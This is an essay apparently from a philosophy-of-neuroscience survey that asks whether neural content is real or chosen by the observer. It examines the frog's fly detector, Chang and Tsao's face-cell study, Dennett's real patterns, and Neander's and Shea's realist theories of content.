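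Hacohen and Vishne's argument against original content starts from the premise that representation is exclusive, meaning that to represent X is to represent only X. If a state represents red, it is an error for the state to occur when the stimulus isn't red. If the state represents "red or moving left", it is not an error for it to occur when the stimulus is green and moving left, so the state doesn't represent red. This raises the question of how one state can represent both motion and colour.

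They compare this with legal marriage. A person can have one spouse in one country and a different spouse in another, even if each country allows only one. If the countries merged, neither marriage could stand. Likewise, a population could represent motion relative to one function and colour relative to another. But both functions exist in nature, and nothing in nature isolates one from the other. Researchers isolate them by focusing on one aspect of the task, so their focus is part of what gives the population each content.

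This last step is doubtful. Places in a race are exclusive too, since nobody comes both first and third in the same race. But a runner can come first in one race and third in another, and has both places regardless of which race a spectator is thinking about. Similarly, a population of neurons might represent motion for one part of the brain and colour for another, even if no scientist is attending to either.

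A realist could also deny that a single state has both contents. In the two-neuron example, a third neuron that added the two activities would respond to X, and a fourth that subtracted them would respond to Y. The sum and the difference are separate properties of the same pair, just as weight and width are separate properties of a coin, and a vending machine can test each one. Hacohen and Vishne hold that the vehicle is the whole population, because both properties depend on all of its neurons. But we could equally say that the sum is one vehicle and the difference another.

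Even if Hacohen and Vishne's argument worked, it wouldn't let an observer choose among the labels for the frog's state. Motion and colour don't compete, since the monkey's brain can get the colour wrong and the motion right on the same trial. But "fly" and "small dark moving thing" do, because snapping at the pellet is a mistake if the fibre represents the first and not if it represents the second. In a footnote, they say they would accept that the frog represents some disjunction of the usual candidates. If the fibre represents "fly or small dark moving thing", the pellet makes that content true, so an observer may not switch to "fly" and call the snap a mistake.

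### The face cells

Heemskerk accepts both of Egan's conditions for the sake of argument and claims that a real study meets them. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017), the neuroscientists Chang and Tsao reported how cells in a macaque's brain respond to faces. They recorded from patches of the temporal lobe where many cells respond much more to faces than to other things.

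They began with photographs of 200 faces and marked landmarks on each one by hand, such as the outline and the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth. They then used a statistical method called principal components analysis to find the 25 combinations of landmark positions that accounted for most of the variation in shape. The most important combination involved the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. Another 25 numbers described appearance, meaning the colouring and texture that remain once differences in shape are removed. Each face was therefore a point in a 50-dimensional space.

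A computer generated new faces by choosing values for the 50 numbers. According to Fierce Electronics' *Researchers Crack the Brain's Facial-Recognition Code*, two macaques saw 2,000 such faces while the researchers recorded from 205 neurons. Each cell's firing rate turned out to follow a simple rule, which *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024) writes as

r = **c** · **f** + c₀

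where r is the cell's response, **f** is the list of the face's features, **c** is a list of weights belonging to the cell and c₀ is a constant. The dot means that one multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. On average, a cell was sensitive to 6.1 of the 50 dimensions.

With just two features, face width and skin brightness, a "shape" cell might have weights of 2 and 0 and an "appearance" cell weights of 0 and 2, both with a constant of 10. A face with width 3 and brightness 1 would make the shape cell respond at 16 and the appearance cell at 12. The shape cell would respond at 16 to any face of that width, however bright the skin was.

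Chang and Tsao found that cells in the middle face patches (ML and MF) mostly encoded shape, while cells in an anterior patch (AM) mostly encoded appearance. Because the rule is so simple, they could reverse it to work out from the cells' firing which face the monkey had seen. They reported that about 200 cells were enough to reconstruct any human face, and Heemskerk describes the reconstructions as highly accurate.

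Heemskerk argues that content is essential in this study because the two kinds of cell compute the same function. Both multiply features by weights and add the results, so the researchers must have told them apart by whether they represent shape or appearance. They couldn't have used location, because each patch also contained some cells of the other kind.

One could object that the cells compute different functions because they have different weights. Heemskerk replies that a cell has the weights it has because it responds to certain features of faces, not because a mathematical principle determines them. We would learn nothing about face recognition from a list of weights if we didn't know which features they belonged to.

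That is true, but Egan can accept it. Her theory proper includes mathematics and facts about covariation, such as the fact that this cell's firing varies with the width of the face. Heemskerk answers that covariation is too loose to explain what content explains. Faces usually come with hands, for example, so a face cell's activity covaries with hands, which play no part in recognising faces. But Chang and Tsao varied each feature independently of the others. They found what the firing varies with when everything else on their list stays the same, which is still a fact about covariation.

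### Would a change of content change the system?

Egan's first condition also requires that a change in content make a difference to the system itself. Heemskerk takes this to mean that it must alter either how well the animal exercises the capacity or the method it uses. Suppose all faces became as flat as a mannequin's, each face gave off its own sound, and the shape cells came to respond to these sounds. If the monkeys could no longer recognise faces, the change in content would have ruined their performance. If they still could, they would be using a different method, and Chang and Tsao's theory would need revision.

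In this example, however, the content changes only because the cells respond to something different, so Egan could explain either result by that change. A better test would change the content but keep the cells' inputs and outputs the same. Egan's Visua example was meant to do this, since the mechanism works the same way whether edges or shadows cause its inputs. But such a case may be impossible under Heemskerk's theory, because content there depends on what the system can distinguish. If Visua can't distinguish edges from shadows, its content under this theory seems to be "edgedow" on both planets.

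To meet the naturalistic condition, Heemskerk again restricts content to differences that the brain itself can detect and decode. Neander uses the limit on detection to rule out Goodman's "grue", because a grue detector would need a clock as well as detectors for green and blue. Heemskerk illustrates the limit on decoding with a neuron that fires at 50 spikes per second for green and 100 for blue. A scientist with a calendar could use this neuron to detect grue. But if the cells that receive its signals treat every rate above 50 as 50, the brain can't even use the neuron to tell green from blue.

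The limit on decoding addresses a common worry about decoding studies. In a paper Heemskerk cites, de-Wit and colleagues complain that neuroscientists tend to ask what an experimenter can read from brain activity when they should ask what the rest of the brain can read from it. In an experiment, Grootswagers and colleagues found that only some of the information they could decode was related to how people behaved.

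Heemskerk admits that Chang and Tsao mostly showed what they themselves could decode. They proposed that the monkey's brain decodes faces in a similar way, but this needs further testing. Heemskerk also concedes that "face" belongs to the gloss. Chang and Tsao gave "shape" a precise technical meaning but used "face" in its everyday sense, and their study provides no evidence that the brain encodes or decodes the property of being a face. This is a large concession because the dispute about content was originally about labels like "face".

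### Does decoding fix a content or a space?

Researchers partly choose the coordinates of the face space. They could describe each face by the sum of its width and brightness and by the difference, width minus brightness, instead of by width and brightness themselves. The face with width 3 and brightness 1 then has a sum of 4 and a difference of 2. The shape cell's response was 10 plus twice the width. Twice the width equals the sum plus the difference, so the response in the new coordinates is 10 + 4 + 2, which is 16 as before. The response depends only on width in the old coordinates and equally on the sum and the difference in the new ones, but every prediction stays the same.

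Some facts don't depend on the choice of coordinates. In either description, making the skin brighter without changing the width leaves the cell's response unchanged. Each cell is insensitive to certain differences between faces, and many cells show almost no response to changes in one of the two properties, shape or appearance. These are facts about the cells, and Heemskerk is right that no researcher invented them.

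Yet knowing which differences a cell ignores doesn't settle what to call the thing it represents. *Information-theoretical analysis of the neural code for decoupled face representation* (2024) uses "texture" for what Chang and Tsao call "appearance", and the change of word makes no difference, but other changes matter more. The shape cells might represent the shape of a face, an arrangement of landmarks that faces happen to have, or a pattern in a picture on a screen. All of these varied together in the experiment, so a decoder that recovers one recovers the others. The study narrows the options a good deal, much as the pellet did for the frog, but the observer still has to choose among those that remain.

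Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, ask what would have happened if Chang and Tsao had built their space from pictures of round fruit instead of faces. With 50 dimensions, a fruit space might also have fitted the cells' responses, and Chang and Tsao didn't specify what result would have counted as a failure. If a fruit space did fit, the success of the face space would be much weaker evidence that the cells represent faces.

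Rossion and Taubert also doubt that face cells matter much for recognising individuals. Macaques need hundreds of training trials to tell each other's faces apart in the laboratory, and do worse when the pictures are new. Their face cells lie mostly in a groove called the superior temporal sulcus. Destroying this region on both sides makes monkeys only slightly worse at recognising individual faces, but leaves them very bad at judging where another animal is looking. Rossion and Taubert conclude that decoding can succeed even with cells that are unimportant for the function a researcher has in mind.

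This is awkward for Heemskerk, who holds that content depends on the capacity that the cells contribute to. If these cells help monkeys to follow each other's gaze more than to recognise each other, "facial identity" describes what the researchers could recover and not what the monkey's brain uses. A realist can treat this as an ordinary scientific mistake that further lesions and recordings could correct. (According to the 2024 paper on perception and memory, researchers had until then examined the code only for unfamiliar faces.) But the correction would come from evidence about what the cells affect, which Egan already counts as part of the theory proper.

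### Can anyone observe a representation?

Thomson and Piccinini (2018) claim in *Neural Representations Observed* that scientists can and do observe representations in the laboratory. If so, Egan's question about what belongs in the theory might seem irrelevant. Philosophers have treated representations as things that a theory posits to explain behaviour. But Thomson and Piccinini think that neural representations are now as well established as neurons, which were also controversial until better stains and microscopes showed that nerve fibres are made of separate cells.

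On their account, researchers observe a sensory representation when they establish that:

- a neural signal carries information about something outside the system
- similar signals correspond in a systematic way to similar external states
- the animal uses the signals to guide its behaviour

One of their examples is MT, an area of the monkey's brain where almost every cell is tuned to movement in a particular direction. Neighbouring cells tend to prefer similar directions. In the 1990 experiment, researchers shifted monkeys' reports of what they saw by stimulating these cells. When researchers inactivated the area with a chemical, monkeys became much worse at judging motion but did as well as before on other visual tasks.

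Another example concerns the blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye and the retina has no receptors. Researchers recorded from cells in the matching region of the visual cortex in capuchin monkeys. The cells responded to stimuli that extended beyond the blind spot, but not to stimuli entirely inside it, and they formed an orderly map of the space within the blind spot. Thomson and Piccinini interpret this activity as the visual system's best estimate of what is in the gap.

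Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, replies that these experiments let us infer representations but not observe them, just as puddles are good evidence of rain we haven't seen. Brain scans measure changes in blood oxygen, from which researchers infer neural activity. An electrode in a single cell comes closer to observing the activity itself. But to decide that the activity is a representation, researchers must check it against criteria like those above, which come from a theory of what representations are.

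Drayson also considers the argument that representations are real because experimenters can manipulate them. The philosopher Ian Hacking held that electrons are real because physicists can spray them at things, whichever theory of electrons is true. The philosopher Bence Nanay argues similarly for representations, citing experiments in which people adjust their reach or grip when an object's position or size changes. Drayson objects that these experimenters manipulated the object and only inferred that a representation had changed. Stimulating MT does manipulate neurons directly. But a sceptic can accept that the current changed the monkey's answers and still deny that the neurons represented anything, because electricity acts on a neuron's voltage and not on its content.

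Drayson argues that we should believe in representations only if our best theories need them, not that they don't exist, which brings us back to Egan. And even if Thomson and Piccinini are right that scientists observe representations, their criteria don't settle what the frog's signal represents. The fibre's firing carries information about flies, food and small dark moving things, and it guides the frog's behaviour towards all three. Their full definition also requires that producing the signal be a function of the system, but Neander and Millikan disagree about what that function is.

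Content would have a more obvious causal role in structural representations, which work like maps. A map represents a region by having a similar structure, and this similarity also makes it useful. If someone redraws the map with Rome north of Paris, its content changes and travellers get lost. If some brain states worked this way, altering their structure would alter both what they represent and how well the animal does. In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, Facchin examines reports on single neurons, neuronal maps and the activity of whole populations, and argues that none of them reveals a structural representation. To count as one, a neural structure must resemble its target, guide action because of the resemblance and be able to do so when the target is absent. The animal must also be able to detect its errors. If Facchin is right, those who want to explain the mind purely by its mechanisms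 can't use structural representations to show that content has a causal role.

### What each side can do with bridging laws

A deflationist such as Egan can accept both the zoologist's law linking "represents a fly" to the fibre's firing and the physicist's law linking "represents a small dark moving thing" to it. She can treat each law as a rule for translating the theory into the gloss. Such rules are useful because "the frog has spotted a fly" is easier to follow than a firing rate. But they don't make content explanatory, because the firing still predicts the frog's snap without the content term.

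Deflationism suits the argument for letting the observer choose, but it weakens the conclusion. The defender of free choice wanted bridging laws to show that each attribution is correct, whereas on a deflationist view they show only that it is usable. The Tuesday theorist's law is also a good translation rule by that standard, and its only fault is that it would confuse people.

A realist might reply that Egan's test is too strict. The energy of a gas's molecules is enough to explain its pressure, but temperature still explains it too, because the gas's temperature is a matter of that energy. Perhaps representing a fly is likewise a matter of some combination of covariation, function and use. Content would then explain whatever that combination explains, even if a scientist could describe the combination without mentioning content. Egan would have to rely on her claim that there is no such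 combination, only different relations that scientists pick out as it suits them. Heemskerk tries to show otherwise by proposing limits on encoding and decoding.

But this reply only shows that content might be another name for facts that Egan already accepts. To show that we need the name, the realist must find something that content explains and a list of covariations does not. One possible example is the generalisation that hungry animals strike sooner at whatever they represent as food. It could hold for frogs, toads and fish whose neurons compute different functions and respond to different shapes. Egan might restate it as "hungry animals strike sooner at things that usually feed them", but that version gives the wrong result for a pellet, which never feeds a frog but may well get a faster snap from a hungry one. She could then try "things that cause the same neural state as their usual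 food", which covers the pellet without mentioning content. The realist needs a case where this version fails and the original holds. Content would then explain something that the covariations do not, and an observer could not replace "food" with "small dark moving thing" without losing the generalisation.

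## Can content depend on a description and still be real?

A realist has to accept that people describe the same brain state in different ways, whether or not she finds such a generalisation, but this need not undermine her realism. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and at 32 degrees Fahrenheit, which are two descriptions of one real temperature. Several philosophers think we describe thoughts in much the same way.

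### What every scale preserves

Suppose a pond is at 10 °C in March, 20 °C in May and 30 °C in July, which is 50, 68 and 86 °F. On both scales, the rise from March to July is twice the rise from March to May, but May's number is twice March's only in Celsius. If both scales are admissible, meaning that each records everything it is supposed to record, then the comparison between the rises is a fact about the pond, and "twice as hot" is a by-product of the scale.

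*Measurement‐Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* traces the use of this idea for mental states to philosophers including Paul Churchland, Davidson and Daniel Dennett in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Churchland compared "believes that p" with "has a mass of n kilograms". We complete the first phrase with a sentence and the second with a number, and both let us state general laws. An object of mass m under a force f accelerates at f/m, whatever the numbers are, so division tracks a physical relation. Similarly, someone who fears that p wants p to be false, whatever p is, so negation tracks a psychological relation.

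Churchland nevertheless argued that there are probably no beliefs, because he expected neuroscience to replace the theory that mentions them. Scientists once calculated quantities of caloric, a fluid they thought made things hot, but there was no such fluid. So the comparison can explain how one state could have several good descriptions, but it doesn't show that the state exists. Churchland's picture of ascription fits the weak reading, on which the observer chooses only the words, but he gives up the claim that beliefs have contents to describe.

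Davidson, in *What is Present to the Mind*, is more optimistic. An English speaker who says that Paul believes the Koh-i-Noor diamond is one of the crown jewels is using one of her own sentences to pick out Paul's state of mind. A French speaker would use a different sentence for the same state, much as two jewellers can give the same weight in carats or in ounces. Davidson thinks it is a mistake to suppose that Paul's mind grasps the sentence, so that a different sentence would mean a different thought.

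Matthews (1994), in *The measure of mind*, outlines a similar account, on which we use propositions to locate psychological states, as we use numbers to locate weights on a scale. A coin that weighs 10 grams isn't interacting with the number 10, and on this account having a belief isn't a relation between a person and a proposition either. Green (1999), in *Attitude ascription's affinity to measurement*, draws the more disturbing consequence that if the relation to a particular proposition comes from our system of description, then so do belief and desire themselves.

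Davidson and Matthews both support the weak reading. Davidson keeps all three realist claims, at least for people's thoughts, because he holds that mental events are identical with physical events, and so equally real, and that they cause actions. Matthews can accept that a real state explains behaviour, but the proposition we use to specify that state belongs to our scale.

### Are "fly" and "food" two scales?

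Anyone who knows a temperature in Celsius can work it out in Fahrenheit. But someone who knows only that there is no fly in front of the frog can't work out whether there is food, because there might be a beetle. A fly doesn't guarantee food either, because it might be poisoned. So "food" is not a one-to-one relabelling of "fly", and only a one-to-one relabelling is sure to keep all the information a neuron carries.

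Davidson could reply that his scales are whole sets of sentences, so a change to one sentence can make up for a change to another. The zoologist makes such an adjustment when she adds a clause about error to her "fly" theory, which then predicts the same snaps as the physicist's. But the two theories still differ on whether the snap at a pellet is a mistake.

If both descriptions are admissible, whether the frog was wrong about the pellet depends on which description we use, just as whether the pond was twice as hot in May depends on the temperature scale, and no fact about the frog settles it. If some fact about the frog does settle it, at least one of the descriptions is inadmissible. We can't use the comparison with measurement to decide between these possibilities, because we have to know what a scale should preserve before we can say which scales are admissible. People could tell that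 one thing was warmer than another before they had thermometers, but nobody can observe that the fibre has fired in error in the same way.

The comparison, like Davidson's argument against strict laws, suits people's beliefs better than it suits nerve fibres. Shea points out that neither Davidson nor Dennett meant their views to apply to representations inside parts of a brain, so we stretch the comparison when we apply it to the frog.

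Having two admissible descriptions is also different from having too little evidence to tell which description is true. A new experiment might help when evidence is short, but if both descriptions are admissible, there is nothing more to find out. *Measuring the Mental* defends the comparison against people who confuse these two situations.

### Patterns with different errors

Dennett's view allows for descriptions that disagree. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses pictures made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program prints each row as ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, so that the picture shows five black squares. It also adds noise by printing some dots in the wrong colour. The squares are obvious with 1 per cent noise, ragged with 25 per cent, and gone with 50 per cent.

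To send someone an exact copy, we could send one bit for every dot, 900 in all, or describe the squares and list the exceptions. The list takes about 73 bits if 1 per cent of the dots are wrong and about 730 if 25 per cent are. At 50 per cent it takes 900, so describing the squares saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy, even if nobody has thought of that description.

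We can do the same with the invented pond that contains pellets. Over 1,000 moments, we would expect 200 flies, 50 pellets and 750 moments with neither. If the frog snaps whenever its fibre fires, it snaps at about 180 flies and 45 pellets, and 30 times at something else. A record of when it snapped takes 1,000 bits, one for each moment. Someone who already knows the day and what was in view could use one of these rules and list the exceptions:

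| Rule | Exceptions | Bits needed to list them |
|---|---|---|
| It snaps at flies | 95 | 453 |
| It snaps at food | 95 | 453 |
| It snaps at small dark moving things | 55 | 307 |
| It never snaps | 255 | 819 |
| It snaps on Tuesdays | 325 | 910 |

All five rules beat 1,000 bits, which suggests that Dennett's test is too easy. The Tuesday rule passes only because the frog usually sits still and most days aren't Tuesdays. It does worse than "it never snaps", so mentioning Tuesdays doesn't help. The rules about flies, food and small dark moving things do much better than either, and it is reasonable to say each describes a real pattern.

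Dennett accepts that two people could ascribe different beliefs to someone, and even make different predictions, with no deeper fact to settle which beliefs are the real ones. The observer would choose between them, and might prefer a simple description with more exceptions to a complicated one with fewer. This choice affects more than wording, because it determines which cases count as exceptions. The frog's 45 snaps at pellets are exceptions if we describe its targets as flies, but part of the pattern if we describe them as small dark moving things. But the observer doesn't create either pattern, and she can't make the Tuesday rule a good one by choosing it.

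An exception to a pattern needn't be a mistake by the animal. The 20 flies that the frog ignored are also exceptions, as are snaps caused by a twitching muscle. If we still use the chosen pattern to judge that the frog was wrong about the pellets, we accept the strong reading for error but only the weak reading for patterns. Dennett can then keep a mild form of the claims that contents exist and help to explain behaviour, but which content the frog's state has will depend on interpretation.

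Philosophers disagree about how much realism this leaves. Davidson reports that Dennett thinks indeterminacy makes mental states less real, but Davidson rejects that inference. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett is committed to realism, and proposes a stricter test based on the length of the shortest program that could faithfully interpret a physical system as having the pattern. This test would count against "flellet", since the program would need a clock, but "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing" might all pass.

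### Features that exist only for an observer

The philosopher John Searle distinguishes features that exist whatever anyone thinks, such as mass, from features that exist only relative to people who use or regard things in a certain way, such as being money. It is still an objective fact that a certain note is worth five pounds, so people can't say whatever they like about its value. But the note would lose that value if everyone who used money disappeared, even though the paper would still exist.

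Searle holds that any content an observer ascribes to a nerve fibre is like the value of the note. To treat the firing as standing for a fly, she must already be able to think about flies. The content she ascribes comes from her own mind, so it can't explain how a brain comes to have content. It also gives the fibre no new causal powers, just as calling a stone a paperweight adds nothing to the weight that holds the papers down.

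Searle holds that only conscious states, and states that could become conscious, have content of their own. A fibre in a frog's eye presumably is neither, so he would accept something like the strong reading for the labels on the fibre but conclude that the fibre doesn't really represent anything. He keeps all three realist claims for conscious thoughts, which may be why, as Davidson reports, he finds it incomprehensible that two quite different interpretations of one thought could both be correct. Davidson answers that only the interpreter's sentence depends on the interpreter, as the number 32 depends on the Fahrenheit scale.

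Searle has a good argument that ascribing content to a brain state can't give it content of its own. But the fibre might have content without anyone ascribing it, for example because of its function. Searle thinks functions depend on observers too. On his view, we say hearts are for pumping only because we value survival. A teleosemanticist can reply that pumping explains why there are hearts now, whether or not anyone values survival.

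### Seeing a frog as an organism

Neuroscientists ascribe content to nerve cells even though philosophers still argue about this question, and some philosophers have asked what neuroscientists are doing when they ascribe it. *Representation Re-construed* responds to Ramsey's complaint that scientists treat a state as representing whatever regularly causes it. By that standard, a gun's firing pin would represent that someone had pulled the trigger. Scientists don't say this, and the paper's explanation is that they ascribe representations only to parts of things they construe as organisms.

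Construing is a kind of seeing-as, like seeing an ambiguous drawing as a duck or as a rabbit. To construe something as an organism, a scientist attributes goals and behaviour to it, and believes that the behaviour promotes the goals and is produced by mechanisms inside the thing. Frogs are easy to see this way, guns are hard, and Herbert, a robot that wandered around a laboratory at MIT in the 1980s collecting soda cans, is somewhere in between. So people are less sure whether Herbert represents cans than whether frogs represent flies.

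Goals also help narrow down the content. A frog can get energy from a fly but not from a pellet, so the paper favours "a small insect is present" over "an insect or a pellet is present". However, a scientist who attributed to the frog the goal of striking at small moving things could defend a different label. The paper describes its conditions for attributing goals and behaviour as loose, and says that scientists need better grounds for attributing them.

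According to the paper, even if the construal settles the content, it doesn't follow that the observer creates it, as the strong reading requires. The proposal is only that scientists *ascribe* representations relative to a construal, which leaves open whether the representations exist relative to one. Someone can see the drawing as a duck when it isn't a duck, and ducks are still real. The construal-based account therefore supports neither reading. It is compatible with the claims that contents exist and don't depend on us, but doesn't defend them. On this account, ascriptions still help explain what cells do. Cells in the visual cortex both detect edges and use glucose, and a scientist who says that they represent edges picks out the description that shows how they serve the animal's goals.

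### What the notion lets scientists do

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond also avoids asking what a representation is. He argues that scientists use the notion to turn the structure of an animal's surroundings into a model of its brain.

Suppose a mouse walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north. The shortest way home is 5 metres, roughly south-west. If the mouse reliably takes the shortest way home, the geometry we use to calculate that route from the outward journey is also a rough model of what its brain does. A researcher who thinks of the brain as representing distances and directions can then look for neural states that correspond to them. Richmond compares this with research on the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that used gears to calculate the movements of the sun and moon. Researchers understand the gears by describing them in terms of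 the sun and moon.

Richmond thinks that scientists who call a response a misrepresentation are marking it as a departure from the process they want to model. They may ignore it as noise or study it for what it reveals, as when people see faces in electrical sockets. If someone responds to a fake face that looks exactly like a real one, Richmond would let scientists call the response correct or incorrect "as it suits our modeling needs". The same rule would let them decide whether the frog is wrong about the pellet.

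Under the rule, some descriptions are still better than others. For example, some activity in a rodent's hippocampus correlates with where the animal intends to turn, but only because the animal moves to one side as it prepares to turn. This is an ordinary scientific reason to say the activity represents the animal's location and not its intention.

Richmond regards himself as a realist because he thinks these explanations can be true and the neural processes they describe are real. An ecologist can truthfully explain a change in fish numbers by a loss of trees, even if no single property makes something a tree. But this isn't content realism, because Richmond neither asserts nor denies that brain states have contents independent of us. He thinks we can understand the explanations without settling the matter. In his view, the notion of representation helps scientists whether or not it picks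 out a property.

He therefore comes close to the strong reading in practice, since what he counts as an error depends on modelling needs, but he doesn't claim that observers create the facts about content. He also gives a good reason not to infer correct content from useful modelling. Your hippocampus is an excellent model of mine, but nobody thinks that mine represents yours. So an observer who shows that "fly" and "small dark moving thing" are both useful models hasn't shown that both are correct content attributions.

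### The case against content pragmatism

A content pragmatist holds that ascribing content is useful, and that the right ascription depends on what scientists want to explain, but that content isn't real. This view fits the strong reading, but it gives up the claims that contents exist and are independent of us. In *Why I’m Not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander argues that the view turns out to be the same as one of its rivals.

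One of her arguments resembles Searle's. An aim is itself a mental state with content, since wanting to explain how toads see is different from wanting to explain how geese fly. If scientists' aims determine which contents to ascribe, we still need to know what gives the aims their content. The pragmatist could restrict the view to what scientists ascribe to parts of the brain, but would then need a separate account of people's thoughts.

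Neander also asks whether ascribing content will be useful in the long run. If it won't, science should eventually stop doing it, and the pragmatist is an eliminativist who thinks it should wait before stopping. If it will, the pragmatist has to explain why ascribing something that isn't there is so useful.

Neander doesn't think the pragmatist can show that content is unreal by pointing out that scientists with different aims ascribe different contents. An ecologist can describe what a toad eats as prey without supposing that the toad represents it as prey. Scientists may also say that the same neurons signal what is there, where it is and which way to turn, but these contents don't compete, any more than motion and colour do for the monkeys that watched moving dots. Contents might compete if one method supported "food", another supported "worm-like", and both explained the toad's abilities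 equally well in the long run. Neander suggests that the state might then really have a different content relative to each method. The observer would choose the method, but not which content it supports. This keeps all three realist claims and needs only the weak reading, though whether a strike at cardboard was an error would also be relative to the method.

In a comment on Neander's paper, Egan replied that she was describing how cognitive scientists ascribe content, not offering a theory of what content really is. Neander answered that it was then less clear where they disagreed. Richmond thinks Neander's objections don't count against someone who never asks what representation is. That seems right, but such a person can't use the view to show that rival content attributions are all correct.

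Another commenter asked about the view that one vehicle really has several competing contents, each supported by a different method. Neander admitted she had no argument against it. Her hunch was that the sciences must eventually agree with the contents of people's thoughts, and that when we think about a rabbit, our thought is about a rabbit and not undetached rabbit parts. But she allowed that some contents may remain indeterminate at lower levels of processing, which include the frog's fibre.

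### Letting the capacity decide

Shea offers a realist explanation of why content seems to depend on what we are explaining. He starts from an animal's task functions. These are outcomes that the animal can bring about in varied circumstances, and does so now partly because similar outcomes in the past led to survival, learning or natural selection. Deliberate design can also give something a task function. In the cases that concern us, a state represents the condition whose correlation with that state most directly explains how the animal achieves these outcomes.

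Shea imagines a rainforest frog that lays its eggs in small pools. Almost all the pools are inside pitcher plants, and the frog finds them by the plants' look and smell. But its eggs need water, not a particular plant, so the frog's state represents water.

We can test a proposed content by asking which correlation would most improve the animal's performance if it were stronger. In the pond with pellets, 180 of the frog's 255 snaps, or 71 per cent, are at flies. If the fibre fired for every small dark moving thing and nothing else, 200 of 250 snaps, or 80 per cent, would be at flies. If it fired for every fly and nothing else, all 200 snaps would be at flies. The test therefore favours "fly" or "food", although "small dark moving thing" shared more information with the firing.

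Shea regards this test as fallible and would prefer to apply it to the conditions in which the behaviour developed. If ancestral ponds contained nothing like a pellet, all three labels would do equally well. We would then have to ask directly which property explains why snapping kept frogs alive, and "food" is a better answer than "small dark moving thing".

The capacity being explained helps determine the content, but Shea denies that content depends on our interests. He thinks there are objective facts about what causally explains what, and that if there weren't, every science would have the same problem.

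Shea calls his view pluralist because he thinks several kinds of function and several kinds of relation to the world can give a state content. This leaves an observer some choice in describing the content, but she can't pick whichever content she likes. Shea doesn't expect a system as simple as the frog's to distinguish flying insects from flying nutritious objects. Perhaps its state has both contents, or one that our words capture only roughly.

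Even then, the observer's choices have to be consistent, just as someone doing a calculation in Celsius can't switch to Fahrenheit halfway through. In the experiment with monkeys and coloured dots, a scientist could say that one signal represents either the colour of most of the dots or the main colour by density. Whichever description she chooses, she has to use it again for the signal that represents which feature will earn the monkey a reward.

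Shea therefore supports the weak reading and keeps all three realist claims. He and Neander are both realists, but they still disagree about the pellet. On Neander's theory of content, the frog represents something small, dark and moving, so it isn't wrong about the pellet. Shea objects that this can't explain why a toad does badly in a place full of small moving things it can't eat. Neander can answer that the toad does badly because such things are no longer a good sign of food. Neither thinks an observer could settle the disagreement by choosing a vocabulary.
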